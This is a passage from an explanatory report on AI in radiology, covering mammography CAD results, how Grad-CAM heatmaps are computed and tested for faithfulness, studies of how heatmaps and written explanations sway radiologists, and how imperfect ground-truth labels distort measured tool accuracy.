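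The effect was smaller in a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician. At the centres that adopted the software, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues then studied digital mammograms, which had replaced the film used in much of the earlier research. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software between 2003 and 2009 against 129,807 read without it, and used cancer registries to see which women were diagnosed within a year.

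| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The software made no difference to the overall detection rate, although radiologists who used it found slightly more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and others without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and her co-authors advise caution about this subgroup result. Facilities also chose whether to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Sensitivity may have fallen because radiologists relaxed when the software left an area unmarked, which Dr. I at Urbanside explicitly refused to do.

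The shrinking effect on recalls is only weak evidence that radiologists gradually learned to disregard the marks, because the software and the images changed over the same years. Lehman and her co-authors also found the same results when they excluded each radiologist's first year of using the software.

Some studies favoured the software. A US group led by Gromet found higher sensitivity with the software and only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. The scoping review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a systematic review in which most studies found that the software increased both a single reader's sensitivity and the number of recalls. The newer mammography AI, discussed later with the screening trials, has a better record than this older software.

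Lehman and her co-authors also calculate that if the software raises sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would help a radiologist find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. At Urbanside's pace of 100 patients a day, she would see 200 to 400 false marks daily and one valuable mark every two working weeks, which would lead anyone to start skimming.

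This history makes the breast radiologists' behaviour understandable, but it does not by itself explain why the lung radiologists behaved differently. The lung radiologists also disagreed with their tool in most cases, and in Lebovitz's earlier account they usually attributed this to false alarms, so frequent disagreement explains little of the difference. The two departments may differ in how often a second look is useful. Dr. V's reason for going back to the tool was "knowing that every now and then it picks up something real".

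"Almost everyone has nodules" in their lungs, as Dr. Y put it, and most of them are harmless, whereas only a handful of women in every thousand who attend screening have breast cancer. A circle marking a possible nodule is therefore far more likely to be right than a star marking a possible cancer. Lung radiologists can also often see within seconds whether a circle contains a nodule, while breast radiologists can't judge a marked patch that quickly. If this explanation is right, how well a tool fits radiologists' doubts and how often they see false marks are closely connected, because both depend on what the tool was built to find. This remains a conjecture, because nobody at Urbanside counted how often a check turned up something useful.

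Research on accuracy gives some support to the lung radiologists' habit. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of studies on lung nodules, found that radiologists detected more nodules with AI but had slightly lower specificity. In one experiment covered by the other review, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, AI did not significantly change sensitivity, which went from 49% to 51% for doctors in training and from 63% to 61% for qualified radiologists.

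### What happened in other hospitals

The UK study of Veye Lung Nodules most closely resembles the Urbanside lung case. Farič and her co-authors held 39 interviews in 2022, 11 of them with consultant radiologists. Those radiologists described the tool as a second pair of eyes and said that it eased their anxiety about missing a nodule, as the fit account predicts. They reviewed the lungs as usual, then looked at the tool's findings and went back to the images if it had found something new. The tool also measured each nodule's volume and compared it with the previous scan, which helped them judge whether the nodule was growing.

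Some of the UK radiologists had also learned where the tool tended to fail. One said that it had a blind spot where the lungs meet the large blood vessels in the middle of the chest, even for big lesions, and that it sometimes had trouble detecting growths inside the central airways. Knowing this, radiologists searched those areas with particular care. They still could not see how the tool reached a result but, unlike the Urbanside radiologists, they could predict some of its errors.

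Confidence in the tool also made some of the lung radiologists check less. One consultant trusted it to pick up everything that looked like a nodule and no longer did the "really in-depth checks" of earlier years, but still examined any of its marks that seemed unconvincing. This lighter search for nodules works only as long as the tool rarely misses anything.

These interviews probably give a flattering picture. The study was part of an evaluation for which the developer had received public funding, the developer's project manager supplied the first contacts at each hospital, and 27 clinicians did not reply to the invitation. The developer also gave the hospitals an unusual amount of help.

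A chest CT tool that analyses several organs was less well received at a hospital in Brisbane. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) carried out 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers (the staff who take the images) before, during and after the tool's introduction. Four radiologists had tried it beforehand and liked it. Once the whole department had it, staff complained of inaccurate results and too much information. Some came to use it as a second safety check, but inconsistent performance, poor communication and uncertainty about legal responsibility limited their trust.

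The Brisbane radiologists also read CT scans, but they didn't value a tool whose output they found unreliable, so rich images were evidently not enough. This supports the simpler explanation that radiologists stop paying attention when too many findings are wrong. The comparison is loose, though, because the tool was a different product and the researchers relied on what people told them.

Experiments suggest that disagreement alone does not make doctors think harder. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while diagnosing cases with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. How well they handled its advice depended on whether they kept track of the quality of their own reasoning and the reliability of the system. Many wrong diagnoses came from physicians who relied on a belief about the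 system or themselves instead of the patient's data, or who searched the data only superficially. A doctor who has already decided whom to believe may therefore return to the image without checking it well.

The same research group found differences between radiologists within a single department. In *Radiologists' Usage of Diagnostic AI Systems*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) studied how radiologists at a university hospital used a tool for assessing strokes. How the radiologists interpreted agreement and disagreement with the tool depended on their confidence in their own diagnostic ability, and they settled into different ways of using it. Some used it to gather information that would reduce their uncertainty, which the researchers call sensedemanding.

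At Urbanside, senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. This doesn't rule out confidence as an explanation, because seniority is not the same as confidence, which Lebovitz and her co-authors did not measure. The stroke radiologists shared a tool, a type of scan and a workplace, so none of these can explain the differences between them.

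## Do heatmaps and written explanations let radiologists check an AI finding?

Urbanside's tools gave radiologists a circle, a star or a number, without reasons. Developers have tried to supply reasons mainly through saliency heatmaps and written explanations. A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image most influenced a model's output. A written explanation, usually from a language model, gives grounds for a diagnosis. Dr. D, who wondered which bones her tool's estimate was based on, might have welcomed either one. Bone-age heatmaps did exist, but Urbanside had not installed them. An explanation could have helped her only if it reflected the tool's actual calculation and led her to a better decision. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately.

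### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the now-standard heatmap methods. It uses the network's feature maps, small grids of numbers in its later layers. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each region of the image. One map might respond to round bright shapes and another to long straight edges, although many learned patterns can't be described so simply.

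Suppose a network has given a chest X-ray a high score for "nodule". Grad-CAM takes that score, y, and calculates its gradient for every cell of every feature map, meaning how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all the cells of a map, which gives the map a single weight:

weight of map k = (1 ÷ number of cells) × sum over all cells of (∂y ÷ ∂A), where A is the value of map k in that cell

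A map with a large positive weight holds a pattern that pushes the nodule score up, and a map with a negative weight holds one that pushes it down. Finally, the method multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

heatmap value in a cell = max(0, weight 1 × map 1 + weight 2 × map 2 + …)

A toy network has two feature maps of four cells each. The gradients for map 1 are 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, which average to a weight of 0.5. Those for map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average to a weight of −0.2.

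| Quarter of the image | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The software stretches this grid over the X-ray and colours it, so the top right quarter is red, the bottom right has a faint warm tint and the left side stays blank.

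Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those regions probably belong to some other category, and because the maps located objects less well when they kept the negative values. As a result, a radiologist can't tell from the heatmap that the top left quarter counted against a nodule, since it looks the same as a region that had no effect.

The grid is also coarse. Where Selvaraju and colleagues give its size, it is 14 × 14 cells, and a common chest X-ray network produces only 10 × 10. A chest X-ray is roughly 40 centimetres across, so each cell in the 10 × 10 grid is about 4 centimetres wide, and a 6-millimetre nodule takes up only a small part of one. Stretching the grid over the X-ray produces the smooth colours on the screen, which make the map look more precise than it is.

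### Where, why, and a box around a lesion

A heatmap colours the region of an image where the patterns that raised the model's score were strongest. People often describe this loosely as "where the model looked", though the network always processes the whole image.

Even a perfect map of those regions would not show why they raised the score. Two X-rays could have the same red patch in the same place, one because of a nodule's ragged edge and the other because a rib crosses a blood vessel there. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this problem with a photograph of a cat. Their heatmap located the cat but was too blurred to show why the network had chosen "tiger cat", so they combined it with an older and sharper method, Guided Backpropagation. The combined picture showed the stripes and pointed ears, which looks much more like a reason, but Guided Backpropagation later did badly in tests.

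A box or circle around a lesion comes from a network trained to locate abnormalities, using images in which people have already marked them. Grad-CAM heatmaps usually come from a network trained only to detect whether an image contains disease. Each circle on Dr. T's CT meant that the software had detected a nodule at that spot, so he could check the scan for one. A heatmap is meant to show which parts of the image influenced the software's output, and a radiologist can't confirm that from the scan alone.

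### Do heatmaps depend on the model at all?

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a heatmap as faithful if it identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. A faithful heatmap may therefore not highlight the disease. If a network has learned to recognise pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap would highlight the corner and not the lungs, which would help an engineer find the problem.

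In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should then change beyond recognition. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, stayed the same however many layers they scrambled. These unchanged maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a basic image filter that involves no training.

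In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise random labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. They point out that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the scrambling test's results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks built so that each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label. A method that fails on one kind of image may therefore be acceptable on another, which is a reason to test on X-rays.

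In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one showing pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and the other pneumonia. They scored each heatmap from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the abnormality without covering much else, and compared the results with those of networks trained to locate the abnormality.

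| | Eight heatmap methods | Average of all training and validation marks | Network trained to locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.465 | 0.596 |

The middle column is the strongest evidence against the heatmaps. Arun and colleagues made that "map" by averaging the places where experts had marked disease in other patients. It is the same for every patient and doesn't use the X-ray being examined, yet for pneumonia it located disease better than seven of the eight heatmap methods. The eighth, XRAI, located disease best but failed the scrambling test, because its maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test but located disease poorly. None of the eight passed all the tests, which also checked whether two separately trained networks produced similar maps for the same X-ray.

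### Do they land on the disease?

Radiologists also disagree about exactly where an abnormality lies, so a fair test has to compare the software with them. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used two separate groups of radiologists. One outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays to provide the reference, and the other did the same task to show how well radiologists agree. A heatmap scored a "hit" when its hottest point fell inside the reference outline, and a radiologist scored one when the point they had chosen as most typical fell inside it.

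Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% below the radiologists'. For lung lesions, the finding closest to what Urbanside's chest radiologists were looking for, the gap was 66%, although with so few examples the true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 92%. The maps did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places at once, which are also the findings a radiologist could most use help locating.

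In the same study, the network was excellent at identifying X-rays that showed tubes, wires or other devices in the chest, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Perhaps the network relied on other signs that a patient had a device, or perhaps it used the device and the heatmap misplaced it. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell which. A radiologist looking at a misplaced red patch can't tell either, so she doesn't know whether to distrust the network or only the heatmap.

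*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether heatmaps show which parts of a chest X-ray a model relies on. It divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered them one at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. If the heatmap is faithful, covering a hot patch should change the output more than covering a cold one. The audit also compared the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines and with boxes deliberately put in the wrong places. Networks built specifically to classify chest X-rays passed all three tests. All the medical vision-language models tested, which take in an image and write text about it, failed at least one.

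This result is more favorable to the older type of network than those of the earlier studies, but covering patches can mislead. A black square is unlike anything in a real X-ray, so the square itself may change the score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes how this problem confounded earlier tests and led researchers to fill the covered area with more natural-looking content.

### Can a heatmap expose a wrong flag?

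When an AI flags a finding, a radiologist mostly wants to know whether that particular flag is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can reveal such errors. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them on about 25,000 other X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, so the test included many errors to detect.

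For each flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. A map spread evenly over the image scored 1. For the better of the two networks, the typical score was about 1.6 for both correct and wrong flags. At the training hospital, the heatmap score separated correct flags from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance (0.5). In Hanoi it reached 0.618, but the model's own confidence, measured as how far its output lay above the flagging threshold, reached 0.685. Adding the heatmap score to a check based on confidence raised the AUC by at most 0.011.

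Chapagai and colleagues argue convincingly that a confident false alarm arises because something in the chest strongly resembles disease, and that the heatmap marks that same thing. In the type of network they used for their main results, before negative values are dropped, the numbers in the heatmap add up to the disease score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heatmap therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image and can't serve as an independent check on it.

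The study's measure is cruder than a radiologist's judgement because it records only whether the colour falls on the chest. Dr. F rejected two circles because they lay on bone, but this measure would have counted bone around the lungs as a good location. The study shows that a heatmap in a plausible region should not reassure anyone. It does not establish whether a radiologist who zooms in on the red patch can spot the error. Testing that would require showing the heatmaps to doctors.

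### What happens when doctors see the explanation

For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. The group included 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays with little formal training. Each participant received eight patient cases, each with a written finding and a proposed diagnosis. Four of the cases, chosen at random, also had arrows on the X-ray pointing to the relevant area. Half the participants were told that the advice came from an AI, and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

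The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4%, which could be due to chance, but the arrows seemed to help them considerably on the one very difficult case. Neither group became much more confident.

This experiment, often cited in favour of explanations, is weaker evidence than it looks. A senior radiologist wrote the advice and drew the arrows, so no participant saw the output of a real explanation method. All the advice was correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so arrows that only made physicians more likely to agree would have produced the same result as arrows that helped them see the abnormality. The researchers also excluded two of the eight cases from the analysis, one because it was a normal X-ray with nothing to point at and the other because of a technical fault.

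In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic setup, with real heatmaps and a model that made mistakes. They asked 113 American radiologists to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven of the images. All the radiologists saw a score from the model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

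| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps reduced false alarms but didn't help radiologists find more lesions. The figures imply that specificity rose from about 68% to 77%, which would spare many healthy people a follow-up CT. But the last two rows show that radiologists who saw the heatmap agreed with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. One would expect this if the heatmap simply made the advice more persuasive.

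The final row deserves some caution because the drop in overruling depends on very few X-rays. The model's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms. Senoner and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true of the 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected circuit boards in the other half of the study, but not of the radiologists. The factory workers overruled 96.9% of the model's errors with heatmaps, against 86.4% without.

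The contrast between the two halves makes sense. If a heatmap marks a component as missing from a circuit board, the worker can see at once whether it is there. A faint shadow on a lung may stay ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it, and the radiologists in the experiment spent only about ten seconds on each image. Urbanside's CT scans and mammograms may also have differed in how easily radiologists could check a finding by eye.

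A model can also be wrong systematically, which is more dangerous than an occasional error. In a randomised study of clinicians that Chapagai and colleagues cite, explanations did not offset the harm from a biased model. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, discuss related work by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations fail to improve results when clinicians don't properly understand what the explanations imply. Jabbour and colleagues recommended involving clinicians in the design and describing models in simple, standard language, rather than abandoning explanations.

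Some explanations help radiologists catch only certain kinds of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used several types of explanation while working out how far a cancer had spread. One type let them check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but it was too shallow to show whether the overall stage followed from those lesions. Another type matched how clinicians reason and earned the most trust, but it took more mental effort to use.

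Researchers often measure the success of explanations by trust, which is a poor substitute for accuracy because trusting a model when it is wrong can harm patients. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four.

### Reasons in sentences

Unlike heatmaps, language models can state a reason for a finding. If a model writes "the nodule has a ragged edge and has grown since last year", a radiologist can check both claims against the images. The explanation may still have little to do with how the model reached the diagnosis.

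RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* summarises a study in which Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested how radiologists handle written explanations from AI. Ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients, first unaided and then with suggestions and written reasons from one of two language models. One model was right in 76% of cases. The other was right in 27%, and the researchers included it to see what happens when fluent advice is usually wrong.

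Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). A reader who would otherwise have rejected half of the correct suggestions would now reject about 44%, and one who would have accepted half of the wrong suggestions would now accept about 63%. Readers with expertise in the type of image were less likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower an acceptance rate of 50% to about 35%. Readers who were confident in their own diagnosis were also somewhat better at resisting it.

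The study had only ten readers, and its cases came from a teaching collection, so they were probably harder and more unusual than a normal day's work. The results are still worrying for less expert readers, who might want written explanations most. In Gaube's study, arrows helped non-radiologists more than radiologists, but all the advice they received was correct. In Lee's study, some of the advice was persuasive but wrong, and less expert readers were more easily misled. A hospital that gives explanatory software to its emergency doctors at night, when no radiologist is available, can expect it to help them more than it would help radiologists, but also to mislead them more easily.

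*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) compared several explanation formats and found that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A differential diagnosis, which lists possible conditions, made readers more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. One possible reason is that readers can disagree with individual steps in a chain of reasoning, but may accept a list without questioning it because they use such lists every day. If so, step-by-step reasoning should help most when the steps refer to things visible in the image.

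### Does a radiologist need an explanation at all?

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues have called explainability in its current form a "false hope". They object mainly that an explanation produced after the fact can't assure a doctor that the decision about a particular patient is right, and may reassure her falsely. They argue that hospitals should ask for thorough evidence that a tool performs well and worry less about how it works. Ghassemi has also tested explanations, as one of the researchers behind the experiment with arrows.

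Lim and colleagues, ethicists who defend transparency, accept much of this. They agree that one can establish a tool's reliability by comparing its outputs with a large set of known answers, even if nobody understands the calculation. But the known answers have to be right, and the comparison yields only an average. A breast radiologist who knows that one flag in twenty is correct still doesn't know which one.

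The model's confidence can help a little to identify false flags. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of their main network's flags in Hanoi, the share of false ones fell from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half whose heatmaps were most centred on the chest lowered it only to 50%. A confidence score beside each mark, which Urbanside's breast tool did not give, might therefore help radiologists more than a coloured overlay.

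Lim and colleagues argue that transparency helps doctors evaluate an AI's recommendation. They imagine a doctor who has chosen one treatment when an AI recommends another. If she can see that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, she can look into it. She might discover a genetic risk she had overlooked and change her mind, or find that the model has made a spurious connection and overrule it. Lim and colleagues call this "critical engagement", and it closely resembles what Lebovitz and her co-authors call engaged augmentation. If the AI is a black box, she can only stick to her own judgment, although the model may be more accurate, or defer to it without learning where she went wrong.

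The argument doesn't account for the Urbanside lung radiologists, who could avoid this dilemma. Their tool was opaque too, but they could check the circles it drew against the CT, and they needed that check more than an explanation. The dilemma does arise in cases like Dr. D's, where a second look offered nothing new.

Lim and colleagues also count an explanation added to a black box as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works. They warn that their argument may not apply as well to looser approximations, and they leave open whether anyone can build explanations that faithful for the most accurate models. A Grad-CAM overlay seems to fall well short of this standard, because it discards the evidence against a diagnosis and shows location without reasons. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to, since Lim and colleagues defend a kind of explanation that radiologists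 reading images mostly don't have, rather than the existing ones that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise.

Some philosophers have proposed that an explanation need not describe how the AI actually reached its recommendation. A second AI could supply good medical reasons for the recommendation, and the doctor could weigh those on their merits. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to justify all her decisions, including the bad ones. His speeches would be worthless as evidence, because he would have argued equally well for the opposite conclusion. They accept that a second AI would be valuable if it pointed out the first one's mistakes, but ask why it wouldn't then be used to make the diagnosis in the first place.

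## How sure are the correct answers against which the tools are tested?

Ghassemi's advice to judge a tool by its results works only if someone knows the right results. Developers train and test tools using labels they treat as correct, which they call the ground truth or reference standard. For many findings, the label is a radiologist's opinion, and a second radiologist might have given a different one. Heatmaps and written reasons can't show whether the label is right, because at best they show how a tool reached its answer.

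### Five tools that disappointed

In 2019, managers in Urbanside's radiology department tried out five AI tools with impressive published scores, and none did as well as they had hoped. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, draws on 11 months spent following 23 of these managers, most of whom also read scans. The researchers observed 31 meetings about the tools and held 22 interviews, sometimes interviewing the same person again to see how her opinion had changed.

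At first the managers looked mainly at the published scores and the qualifications of the people who had labelled the data. Then they ran pilot studies, in which Urbanside radiologists labelled local cases and the managers checked how well each tool's answers matched the radiologists' labels.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Urbanside's labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Tumor Segmentation (outlines three regions of a tumour on MRI) | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Moved forward |
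| Bone Age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Moved forward |
| Chest Triage (moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue) | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Moved forward |
| Breast Mammo (marks and scores suspected cancers) | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgment | Unclear |
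| Breast Ultrasound (grades a spot the radiologist has outlined) | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgment | Unclear |

The brain scores measure how well the tool's outline overlaps with the expert's, where 1 means the two are identical. The paper lists the other scores as AUCs. Breast Mammo came from a research group affiliated with the hospital and was not the department's everyday mammography software.

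When the managers saw the brain tool's outlines on a screen, one of them, whom the paper calls Vivian, called the result "atrocious" and said that it took "half the scalp with it". The paper reports the pilots' results through reactions like hers and gives no scores, so it's unclear how far each tool fell short. A poor result may mean that the local labels are wrong, that the hospital follows different conventions from the developers, that its patients and scanners differ, or that the tool is bad. Uncertain labels can't excuse the brain tool's error, though, because it marked scalp as tumour.

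But the managers soon doubted their own labels as well. When they displayed one of the senior neuroradiologist's outlines, they noticed patchy areas in the core of the tumour and argued about how each of them would have drawn it, since neuroradiologists have several accepted methods that give different outlines. In the bone-age pilot, Nadia realised that radiologists differ from one another and perhaps from their own earlier readings, and said she had "no idea how good" the experts were.

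The managers still went ahead with three of the tools, because they compared each one with what the department was already doing. Vivian thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". The managers also hoped the bone-age tool would help them examine and improve a method that had no agreed standard. With Chest Triage, a radiologist would still read every X-ray, so a false alarm would matter little as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases. The department chair had also already approved Chest Triage.

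The breast tools might have introduced errors or raised costs, and the managers could not find a benefit that justified the risk. The ultrasound tool also took time to use because a radiologist had to draw a box around each spot in two views.

The argument for Chest Triage is sensible, provided someone checks how many urgent cases it misses. Vivian's argument is weaker, because a tool that outlines the wrong tissue can make an already bad measurement worse.

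Strangely, the two tools that stalled were the ones whose developers had used biopsies or long follow-up to establish the correct answers. Breast radiologists know what counts as a reliable answer, so the managers could see that their own pilots didn't meet that standard. Stella said that both the model and the radiologist were often wrong in the Breast Mammo pilot. A pilot that relies mostly on one radiologist's opinion can show where the tool and the radiologist disagree, but it can't refute a result that developers obtained with biopsies.

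### The missing mammograms

Lebovitz and her co-authors explain the managers' disappointment by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is knowledge that someone can write down, such as the diagnosis "benign". Know-how is the practised skill of reaching a diagnosis, which includes comparing images, ordering another scan and asking a colleague. A label records the diagnosis but not how the radiologist reached it.

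Their main example is Breast Mammo. The managers found that the radiologists in the developers' study had judged each mammogram without seeing the woman's earlier ones. The developers had withheld them so that people and software would work from the same image. Lola, one of the managers, said this was "not even close to real practice". Dr. Z, for instance, had relied on earlier images to dismiss an AI mark. Lebovitz and colleagues report that radiologists consider it malpractice not to look at earlier images.

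The published accounts conflict on what these readings were for. The text of the 2021 paper describes the radiologists as labellers, but its table lists biopsies as the labels. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), an article for managers, says that a panel of radiologists supplied the labels after looking at single mammograms.

If the panel of radiologists supplied the labels, the developers tested the tool against answers that no breast radiologist would accept as final. If the labels came from biopsies, they were much sounder, and the radiologists were only there to be compared with the tool. The problem would then be that the radiologists, whose AUC was 0.11 lower than the tool's, were working without evidence they normally use. Lola called them "readers", the usual word for the people in such a comparison, which is slight evidence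 that the labels came from biopsies.

The know-how argument therefore applies mainly to tools tested against opinions formed from too little evidence. It has little force against a biopsy result, which doesn't depend on how a radiologist reads an image. Software that sees only one mammogram still has less information than a radiologist, but this limits what the tool can achieve and doesn't make the test unfair.

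### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has only yes-or-no answers. The labels are right with probability p, the tool is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The tool matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give:

measured agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the labels are right 90% of the time, the formula gives the first three rows of this table. It doesn't apply to the fourth tool because it assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent of the labellers', and this tool has learned to make exactly the mistakes they make.

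| Tool | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Very good, with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| As good as the labellers, with independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| Copies the labellers' errors | 90% | 100% |

Suppose one in ten of the labels used to test the tools is wrong. A tool that reproduces every label would score 100% despite getting one case in ten wrong, while a tool that is always right would score 90%. A manager who chose by score would therefore buy the less accurate tool.

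If the errors are independent and someone knows how accurate the labels are, it's easy to recover the true figure:

q = (measured agreement + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

If a tool scores 86% against labels that are 90% accurate, its estimated true accuracy is (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80, or 95%. But nobody knows how accurate the labels are, because measuring that would take a better set of labels. Agreement between labellers can help estimate it. Two radiologists who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 82% of cases. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they'll agree more often and seem more accurate than they are. Real errors are probably neither fully independent nor identical.

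Label errors distort test results even more when a disease is rare. Suppose 6 of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, and the labeller identifies all 6 but also wrongly labels 1% of the healthy women, about 10, as having cancer. The labels are 99% accurate overall, but about 10 of the 16 women labelled as having cancer don't have it. A perfect tool would flag only the 6 who do, so its measured sensitivity would be 38%.

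Labellers also miss cancers. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research finding that radiologists in the US miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first mammogram. If the label is a radiologist's opinion, the test counts a false alarm when the software finds one of these cancers.

### How often do experts agree on a nodule?

*Gold standards and expert panels* (Miller, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2004) points out that doctors generally don't biopsy or remove small lung nodules, so researchers usually rely on a panel of experts to decide the correct answers. The results depend heavily on the panel.

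The best-known example is a public database of 1,018 chest CT scans, built by seven academic centres and eight companies. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) describes how four experienced chest radiologists marked each scan independently, then reviewed their marks alongside the anonymous marks of the other three. They did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 spots that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 millimetres or more, all four marked only 928 (35%) that way.

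A smaller study from the same project separates spots that radiologists overlooked from spots they disagreed about. According to *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, four radiologists read 30 scans. On the first reading, at least one of them marked 71 spots as nodules of this size, and all four marked 24. They agreed more after seeing each other's marks, with the total falling to 59 and the number of unanimous marks rising to 27. But 17 of the 59 spots still had only one radiologist's mark. The other three had a chance to look at each of these spots and didn't think it was a nodule of that size.

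*Assessment of Radiologist Performance* (2009) used 25 scans on which four chest radiologists had marked nodules. The researchers combined the marks of two or three radiologists into many different sets of correct answers, then tested the remaining radiologists against them. The sets contained between 15 and 89 "true" nodules. Average sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 83.2%, depending on how a true nodule was defined. A tool with a sensitivity of 70% could therefore look better or worse than an experienced radiologist, depending on the definition.

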